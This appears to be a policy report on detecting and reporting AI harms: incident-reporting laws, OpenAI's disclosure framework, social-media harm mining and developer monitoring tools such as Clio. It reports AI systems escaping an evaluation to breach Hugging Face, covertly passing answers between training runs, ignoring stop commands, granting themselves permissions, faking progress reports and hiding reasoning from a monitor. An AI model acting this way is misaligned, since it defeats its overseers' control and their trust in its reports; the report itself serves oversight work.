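OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice for general-purpose models. Its agents exposed a gap in that code when they filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither cleanly.

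California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
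- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping control. Read literally, "foreseeable" excludes a disaster that nobody could have predicted.

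The governor's office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The only definitions the law requires a state department to review every year are those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report. The law doesn't schedule any review of the list of reportable events, although legislators can amend that list at any time.

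New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but allows only 72 hours to report one, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final amendments, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, give the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York may therefore be able to clarify the duty without passing another law.

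At the federal level, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer explains that these practices define a "control incident" as any significant step that an agent takes without instructions and that undermines the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

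This definition is the broadest in the American rules because it requires neither injury nor a minimum amount of damage. But it covers only one kind of failure. If a chatbot follows its operator's instructions and gradually makes some users dependent on it, there is no control incident to report.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the definition of a reportable incident shared by California, New York and Illinois. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the definition's deception category could apply.

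Each part of that category was disputable. The models had bypassed restrictions and taken the answers to their test, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. The breach happened during an evaluation, though not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited. They concluded the duty arguably did not apply.

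Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company ...". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law at all. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

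The breach was a fairly easy test of whether a reporting law covers new kinds of harm, because the drafters of SB 53 had foreseen the mechanism and named autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers. But they set the required damage so high that the first known case fell below it. A harm whose mechanism nobody had foreseen would have to reach the threshold and also happen to fit the law's list.

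### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a broader duty to publish the material risks to their business. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Because the duty isn't limited to a fixed list of risks, a new kind of AI harm could in principle appear early in company filings.

*Whose Risks Count?* tests how often the filings cover AI harms, using 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases. A language model sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event.

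| When a company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The first row overstates how informative the filings are. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, which would not help anyone recognise a particular harm. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. *Whose Risks Count?* cites an earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla that found a similar rate of 1.3%.

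The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. This fits the purpose of the duty, since a harm spread across the public seldom leads to a lawsuit that would worry investors.

Coverage has improved, as the share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to mention many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests they were reacting to the same event and perhaps to the attention AI was getting. When an incident involved a risk that a company had not mentioned before, the company added it to its next filing only 9% of the time.

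The sample also leaves out private companies. OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misalignment, by which it means cases where AI systems fail to follow human values and safety goals. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their request for disclosure is overruled.

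OpenAI released six reports with the framework, all about unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model had added unauthorised instructions to summaries of its own work, including some to disregard its constraints. In another, models had used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. None of the six involved a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI can collect such cases under the framework because employees need only a suspicion to report one, and because the company says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

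The dates suggest OpenAI was slow to notice some of the behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all of it in the previous six months, so no earlier than March. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are correct, about five months passed before anyone noticed that incident, and the promised deadlines would not have started until someone did.

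The framework is open-ended only within misalignment, and OpenAI decides what to publish. Reports about scams or harmful advice would need another route unless staff considered them misalignment. OpenAI promised the framework only after the wiki incident became public. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks.

### Proposals for wider duties

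GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would have mattered in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the breach. The federal practices already cover near misses but are voluntary.

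A law that lists reportable near misses can still leave out any incident that is not on the list. Arnold and Llerena go further and would base the duty to report on what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including anything unexpected. They argue that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or greater danger, so a law should not require the company to establish this first. Such a duty would be hard to enforce, because a company could say that it had expected the behaviour, and a court would have trouble deciding whether it had.

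The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University is more concerned about who has to report. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the danger from AI agents. They prefer criteria based on an agent's autonomy, tools and the setting it works in. They also want reports from companies further along the supply chain, because the developer of a model that anyone can download may never see how it fails.

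Wei and Heim, who draw on nine other industries, likewise recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study they cite estimated that the agency's reporting systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. A similar arrangement for AI could collect signs of a new harm from doctors or teachers before the developer knew of it.

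Better reports would also help. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers also keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but the rules did not require an outside investigation.

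### Burden, confidentiality and too many reports

Companies would have to spend time on these reports, possibly while still trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, with details later, and periodic reports for less urgent events. They also warn against a duty that applies only to the findings of a risk assessment, because a company could avoid it by assessing less.

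Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems combine learning with punishment, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. They suggest running separate systems for each. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly.

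California protects companies by exempting incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the reports each year. Outside researchers will therefore have little chance of noticing that two unusual reports describe the same new harm, so the agency's staff would have to make the connection.

They would find this harder if they also received large numbers of near-miss reports. In Wei and Heim's hospital study, fewer than 1% of incidents did major harm. If AI incidents were similar, a regulator that went from requiring reports of only major harms to requiring reports of all incidents would receive over a hundred times as many. Arnold and Llerena suggest that regulators could stop requiring reports of some events once they understand them well. This would leave staff more time for unfamiliar cases,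 but regulators would lose the running count they need to tell whether a known harm is getting worse, unless companies supplied periodic totals.

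## Collecting users' accounts from social media

People harmed by an AI system can describe the harm online the same day, without waiting for a company to file a report or a journalist to write a story. Researchers can collect such posts in bulk, much as Google once used web searches to estimate influenza cases. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for *Move Fast and Mend Things*. Most of the team works at Google. They say the method "compresses harm-detection timelines from months to days".

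### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, so Rowe and colleagues first chose which ones to read. They labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to identify posts about AI harm. They ran the model on a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026 and selected the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of such posts. After refining the instructions with another 310 hand-labelled posts, they ran the model on 18 months of posts from the selected subreddits and kept 575,000, about a tenth.

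The team defined harm broadly, to include worries and complaints as well as injuries and losses. A post had to be at least 50 words long and mention an AI tool explicitly. They left out comments because their data included only some of them.

Next, the model summarised each post and extracted short concepts, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", from the summaries. This produced 1.6 million concepts. The model merged similar ones in batches of 200, over several rounds, until 43,000 remained. The team ranked these by the number of posts behind each one and gave the top 20,000 back to the model, which organised them into a two-level list of 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

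Finally, the model assigned each post to every category that applied. Two researchers checked 60 posts and judged 89% of the labels correct. The computing for the whole analysis cost about $3,500, so a regulator or a small charity could afford to repeat it.

The categories include scams, privacy violations, psychological distress and the actions of autonomous agents. The largest is user frustration, which applies to 45% of posts. Many of these posts concern routine product problems, which Rowe and colleagues consider a low priority for policymakers.

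### How much the filter misses

Two researchers checked the filter on 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. The published scores imply that 35 of the kept posts were about AI harm, as was one of the rejected posts. Precision is the share of the filter's selections that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds:

precision = 35 / 50 = 70%

recall = 35 / (35 + 1) = 97%

The recall figure is too optimistic for the full collection. The test used equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, but the filter actually rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million rejected posts was about AI harm, the filter missed about 100,000. It correctly kept about 400,000, so recall would be:

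400,000 / (400,000 + 100,000) = 80%

Even this figure is rough, because it depends on a single missed post. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would put recall between about 40% and nearly 100%.

Missing a fifth of the posts about a common harm would make little difference, since thousands would remain, but it could matter more for a new harm. Rowe and colleagues designed the filter to favour recall so that it would catch unusual descriptions, but they developed it from examples they already recognised as AI harm. They did not test whether it works as well on unfamiliar harms.

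### What expert lists lacked

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit list with the MIT AI Risk Repository's list of 24 risks, which experts compiled from existing research. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of these risks and partly covered eight. It did not cover the other three, which were the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Where coverage was partial, the Reddit list was often narrower. For example, it included cyberattacks but not weapons development.

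This comparison was the main check on the list as a whole, and it tests whether the method can find harms that experts have already named. A list could match all 24 risks without containing anything new. The harms that appeared only in the Reddit list are better evidence about detection. They include:

- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion;
- delivery drivers' and data labellers' complaints about unpredictable pay algorithms;
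- the use of people's data to train AI without their consent, sometimes after an update has reset their privacy settings;
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI tools before the tools are ready.

The Reddit list is also more detailed in places. It divides privacy into four subcategories, which distinguish between a user's fear that a chatbot will leak therapy-like conversations and an employee's decision to paste customer records into one. These problems have different remedies, so the detail is useful even though privacy is a familiar concern.

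Grief over AI companions is the most striking addition. About 8,500 posts described it, or 1.5% of the total, and more than half came from three subreddits. The weekly count jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Some users wrote as if they were mourning a friend. Others rejected that description and said they only wanted to choose their model's tone.

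But people had recognised this harm before the Reddit analysis, even though the MIT list lacked it. Rowe and colleagues cite an article from June 2025, two months before the first jump, in which De Freitas and Cohen warned that changes to companion apps could distress users. The backlash in August was also strong enough for OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back temporarily. The Reddit analysis is still useful to the people who maintain expert lists, because it found a gap in them.

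### Whether the method shortens detection

Rowe and colleagues do not measure lead time for any harm. They do not report when their method first identified a harm or when that harm became widely known. Their claim of speed rests mainly on posts about grief, which increased within days of changes to the chatbots. They found this by plotting the posts by week and matching the peaks to events they already knew about.

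The peaks show that users post quickly, so the first trace of a harm can appear on Reddit almost at once. In this case, the harm was recognized much later. The analysis used a version of the language model from August 2026, a year after the first peak and six months after OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o. The choice of subreddits also depended on what people were discussing in May and June 2026, which nobody could have known in 2025.

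Running the analysis every week, as the team suggests, would remove much of this delay. The steps that build the list could still drop a new harm, because they favour common concepts. The team discarded 23,000 of the 43,000 merged concepts for being less common. The model then compressed the other 20,000 into 47 subcategories, an average of more than 400 concepts each. Even the smallest subcategory, on plagiarism and missing attribution, has 1,324 posts.

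Rowe and colleagues looked for the MIT risks that their list lacked or only partly covered, and found relevant posts, but too few to justify a separate category. A harm with 50 posts would at best be included in a broader category. For example, one subcategory combines self-harm, delusions and psychosis, so a rise in delusions alone would be hard to see.

The best place to look for new harms may be the material the paper does not analyse, including the 23,000 less common concepts and the 21,629 posts that the model labelled "Other". Many of these are probably irrelevant, since about 30% of what the filter kept was not about AI harm. But someone could read a few hundred of the "Other" posts each week and look for cases that resemble one another.

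The team could also have partly tested detection. Their cost figures include a separate run on 12 months of data, with about 327,000 posts. Comparing the list of categories from that run with the 18-month list could have shown whether new categories emerged as the data grew, but the team reports no such comparison.

Cybersecurity researchers have properly tested how much earlier social media monitoring can detect threats. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) monitored X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for 31 days and compared its findings with public lists of threats. It found attackers exploiting software flaws up to 13.4 days before the US government's catalogue listed those flaws. It also collected technical clues, such as the addresses of fraudulent websites, and each of the six public lists in the comparison lacked at least 83% of them.

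Researchers can make this comparison because fraudulent websites have addresses and software flaws have standard numbers, which let them match the same threat in two sources and compare the dates. A new AI harm has no such identifier, and users may describe it in many ways. Nakano and colleagues were also looking for more examples of familiar threats, such as phishing and malware. Their results show that social media can speed up tracking, although 13.4 days is the longest lead they report for software flaws, not a typical one.

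### A search for scheming on X

*Scheming in the wild* used posts on X to look for AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers do not want. The search ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contain a term from either a list about misbehaviour (such as "sabotage" and "without permission") or a list of reactions (such as "terrifying" and "can't believe").

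| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The researchers expected many false alarms in the early stages and relied on the final score to remove them. They tested the scoring on 52 posts, and the chosen model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. However, they had selected these posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test does not measure how many of the 698 incidents are false alarms.

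That number could be large even if the model rarely makes mistakes. If it wrongly passed only 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 365 of the 895 posts that passed would be false alarms, or 41%. The scores are another reason for caution, because 516 of the 698 incidents received a 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 means that scheming is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the account has doubtful credibility.

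Removing duplicates was difficult too. One story, about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software also merged six reports of Claude deleting data, which a manual check found to be six separate events. Analysts need to separate events correctly to detect a new harm, because six similar events may reveal a pattern, while many posts about one event show only that it attracted attention. The manual check covered only groups of three or more posts, so some pairs of separate events may still count as one.

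The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so general interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase. But the study did not measure exposure, and several popular AI agents came out during those months. It acknowledges that wider use or a greater readiness to report could also explain the rise.

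The study's clearest contribution is evidence that behaviour known from laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use. Agents got around restrictions on deleting files, claimed to have done work they had not, and gave themselves extra permissions. Researchers had foreseen such behaviour, but nobody was systematically looking for it across different companies' products. The study reports that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents it found, but gives no figure.

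The researchers also made a few possible discoveries by reading individual cases. In one, a model may have disguised its reasoning from a second model that summarised it for users, although the researchers could not verify the screenshot. In others, models wrongly assumed they were being tested and changed their behaviour. These are new forms of a known concern. A harm unrelated to scheming would have received a low score even if one of the reaction words had brought it into the collection.

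The scoring model also rated how new each behaviour would be to AI safety researchers. This was the most open-ended part of the search, but the study does not report the ratings. It also does not compare any post's date with the date the press or specialists first noticed the behaviour, so the search's lead time is unknown.

### Who posts and what they notice

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and they did not systematically test their method in languages other than English. X over-represents technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, which helps explain why so many of the scheming incidents involve coding agents. Even these users may not post about an incident if the evidence contains their employer's confidential information. A harm that mainly affects older people or hospital patients could therefore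 spread for a long time before it appears in either collection.

People also tend to write about themselves. In the Reddit data, more than 70% of posts described harm to the person posting. Reddit is therefore a good source on lost work, distress and unfair treatment, but a poor one on harms spread across society, such as the concentration of power.

Users cannot report problems they do not notice. One Reddit user said that an AI agent had repeatedly described a system as "fully set up", and that they discovered only by testing it that a crucial part did not exist. *Scheming in the wild* found no clear cases of models misrepresenting their own reasoning, and suggests that users may be unable to spot them.

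Other victims notice the harm without knowing that AI caused it. Their posts don't mention an AI tool, so the Reddit filter excludes them. This is a serious limitation for detecting new harms, which few people connect with AI at first. A filter that also accepted posts about unexplained problems would catch some of these cases, but it would let in far more irrelevant posts.

Users can also wrongly blame AI. One job applicant spent nearly an hour recording interview answers, was rejected within five minutes of submitting them, and concluded that software had judged their expressions and tone of voice. The speed makes an automated decision likely, but the applicant could not know what the software had measured, so an analyst who counted the post as evidence of facial analysis would be relying on the applicant's guess.

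### Posts written by AI

AI may have written some of the posts about AI harm. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and found little machine-written text overall, but as much as 9% in some communities in some months. It was more common in communities for technical knowledge and social support, and rare in those about mental health. The estimates are conservative because the study counted only fairly long texts that its software identified as machine-written with high confidence.

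The share on Reddit may have risen since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of all web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, but this figure cannot be applied directly to Reddit. A machine-written post can still be truthful, since someone may ask a chatbot to help describe a real experience.

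Fabricated accounts are a greater problem, and AI has made them easier to support with false evidence. In January 2026, a supposed software engineer claimed on Reddit that a food delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and offered lower pay to those with high scores. The post received 86,000 upvotes. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the poster then sent a journalist an employee badge and an 18-page technical document. The badge carried a hidden watermark from Google's image generator, and a former engineer at a ride-hailing company found mistakes in the document. DoorDash's chief executive had denounced the post before the hoax was exposed, according to Fortune (2026).

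The post's text may have been written by AI too. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* says that detection software and chatbots flagged it, but such tools can be wrong. The hoax also resembled real complaints. Rowe and colleagues' subcategory for unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms contains about 34,000 posts, and they describe no step for removing fabricated accounts.

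One false post among 34,000 would barely affect the count. But an analyst looking for a new harm may have only five posts to work with, and two fabricated ones could make a coincidence look like a pattern. The analyst would need to ask the people who posted for evidence before issuing a warning. *Scheming in the wild* recommends links to conversations on the chatbot company's own site, which are harder to fake than screenshots. These can confirm what the chatbot wrote, but the analyst would still need other evidence of harm.

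## Developers' monitoring of how their models are used

Users can report a problem with a chatbot conversation only after it has happened, and only if they noticed something wrong. The company that runs the chatbot often has a record of the conversation itself, so it can look for harms that users missed or never reported.

Staff can't read millions of conversations a day, so software has to choose which ones they look at. This software is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a particular kind of content. For example, a company that prohibits spam trains a classifier on examples of spam, then uses it to block similar requests or refer them to staff. This kind of targeted search suits tracking, because a classifier can check every message and keep a running count. But developers can't train a classifier to detect a harm that nobody has described, because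 they can't collect examples of it.

Clustering is more open-ended because it doesn't start from a list of violations. Software groups similar conversations, and staff look through the groups for anything worrying. *Clio* (2024) introduced an early system of this kind at Anthropic. The company calls the use of classifiers and planned tests "top-down" and Clio's approach "bottom-up".

### How Clio works

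Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the full research paper, describe a process with five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Tamkin and colleagues call each such attribute a facet. Software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages, directly.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of clusters by placing each one in the cluster whose average is nearest.
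3. A stronger language model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as "writing assistance" down to thousands of specific ones.
5. Analysts explore the hierarchy as a tree or a map. They can colour the clusters by their growth or by how often Claude refused the request, and they refer suspicious ones to the staff who enforce Anthropic's rules.

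Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. They tested it on 19,476 invented conversations about 20 subjects, and it assigned 94% to the right subject. On a second set, about subjects such as illegal drugs and dangerous home surgery, it assigned 84% correctly. Both sets had about a thousand conversations on each subject. A new harm might account for only a few conversations in a far larger sample, so these results provide little evidence about whether Clio would separate it from the rest.

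The question in the first step also limits what analysts can find. In the invented case of the AI meal planner that recommends a potassium-based salt substitute, grouping conversations by the user's request would put the dangerous ones under healthy recipes, along with thousands of harmless ones. The danger is in the planner's advice, so analysts would need to ask what it recommended. Even then, a model might classify the advice as sensible if it had no information about the user's kidney disease.

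### What Anthropic found with Clio

In late September 2024, Anthropic identified a network of automated accounts using Claude to write search engine spam. Many of the accounts had asked for keywords on the same topic. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes the network as an "island" on Clio's map, separate from the popular subjects. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that writing keywords for one's own blog is fine, but doing it "across tons of accounts" is a problem. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them.

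Search-engine spam was already a familiar harm, and Anthropic already prohibited coordinated abuse. The new finding was that this group was spamming search engines in a way that filters for individual conversations could not detect. This counts as detection, though a modest form of it. Platformer reports only that the accounts had started earlier that year, so it is unclear how quickly the group was found.

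Tamkin and colleagues report two similar cases. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the other, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Both cases also broke existing rules. Clustering helped because the evidence was spread over many conversations.

Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems at two moments of greater uncertainty. The first was the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues do not describe any new harm that staff found.

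The second was the run-up to the 2024 US elections. Claude first picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio sorted these into clusters. Staff reviewed the clusters, ran Clio again on the suspicious ones, read some conversations and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited. The search was open-ended only within a subject staff had chosen because they expected trouble there, so it would have missed a new harm in, say, tax advice.

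Clio has been useful for checking classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score a sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged it. The correlation was 0.71, which means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The clusters on which they disagreed showed where the classifiers might be going wrong:

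- The classifiers often missed sexually explicit content when the user asked for a translation.
- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.
- They wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, probably because of the personal details, and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

The study uses the model's score as the correct answer, although that score could also be wrong. In a check, the model ranked 200 conversations much as human reviewers did (a rank correlation of 0.84). Most of the missed content was of kinds Anthropic already had rules about, so this use of Clio mainly improves tracking.

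### How the minimum cluster size hides rare harms

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it keeps only clusters that contain enough different conversations and accounts. Otherwise, a summary might describe something that only one person or a small company had discussed. The same rule also hides rare harms. If the minimum were 50 conversations and a harm occurred in 1 of every 100,000, a sample of a million conversations would contain about 10 cases, and no analyst would see the cluster even if the software grouped them perfectly.

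Anthropic says in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that it merges some clusters below the minimum size, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Ten cases of a new harm might therefore be counted under a heading that describes something else.

Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size when it uses Clio to enforce its rules, so its safety staff can see small clusters that other analysts cannot. They can also trace these results to individual accounts, which they could not do with the research version. But clustering still depends on repetition, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. An unusual conversation may join the nearest large cluster, whose title will describe the other conversations in it.

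### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic soon began using Clio for more than safety. In February 2025 it launched an index of how people use AI at work, based on about a million conversations from one week, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). It has since renamed Clio Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

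Outsiders can find things that a developer would not think to look for. Earlier research suggested that people mostly avoid delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Stanford group checked whether they do delegate it, and found such work in more than half of the conversations. The group measured exposure rather than harm, but its finding suggests that mistakes by Claude could have more serious consequences than researchers had assumed.

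The pilot also showed that the tool can easily mislead. If a question about what went wrong in each conversation doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will name a problem every time. The instructions for writing cluster titles also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic acknowledges that the tool favours recall over precision and warns researchers not to use such clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Anthropic also removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

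According to the appendix, two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, partly because Claude words its answers differently each time. An analyst who compared this month's clusters with last month's would therefore see some apparently new ones even if usage had not changed. Before treating a new cluster as a warning, the analyst would need to repeat the run and see whether the cluster returned.

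Anthropic used the tool again before the 2026 midterm elections. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that about 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If the second percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations. That is probably below any minimum cluster size, and so few that the true rate could easily be half or double the reported one. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), also from Anthropic, says that misuse "remained rare" even though more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting.

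Anthropic organises its public reports on misuse around known dangers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, surveillance and scams. Readers can learn about new tactics within these areas, in some cases about nine months after Anthropic disrupted the operations that used them.

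### OpenAI's search for conversations that go badly

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find misalignment in its models. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, starts from the idea that users often show when a model has failed them, even if they do not realise what went wrong. They may become frustrated, discouraged or upset as the conversation continues.

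The method has three stages. First, language models acting as judges search past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user's mood worsens. The search covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Next, without a list of problems to expect, the judges assess whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change, and quote evidence. Finally, software clusters their diagnoses to show which problems recur.

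Some of the failures would have been hard to find in any other way. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. The code may have worked as written, so the mistake became clear only from the user's reply. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

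Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That makes mood a useful clue, but a weak one. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, so suppose that the user's mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of these and 1% of the rest:

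violations where the mood worsens = 100 × 0.02 = 2

violations elsewhere = 900 × 0.01 = 9

Searching only the first group would miss 9 of the 11 violations. The link may also not be causal, since long conversations give the user more time to become annoyed and the model more chances to break a rule.

The most serious gap is harm that the user enjoys. If a chatbot praises a poor business plan, the user may be pleased until the money runs out months later. In early results from the Oxford group in Anthropic's pilot, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This suggests that a search for unhappy users would tend to pick up justified disagreement and miss flattery. The results are tentative, because Claude labelled the users' feelings and the original tests of the tool did not check labels of that kind.

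Conversations also don't reliably show harm to third parties. One ChatGPT user asked for help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed the conversation only because they read the pleas as signs of the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The judges would probably have missed a fraudster whose messages sounded cheerful.

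### How well OpenAI tested the search

In one of the main checks, the search reproduced known differences between three OpenAI models. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 had more problems with conversational tone and made fewer untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These results matched users' comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes.

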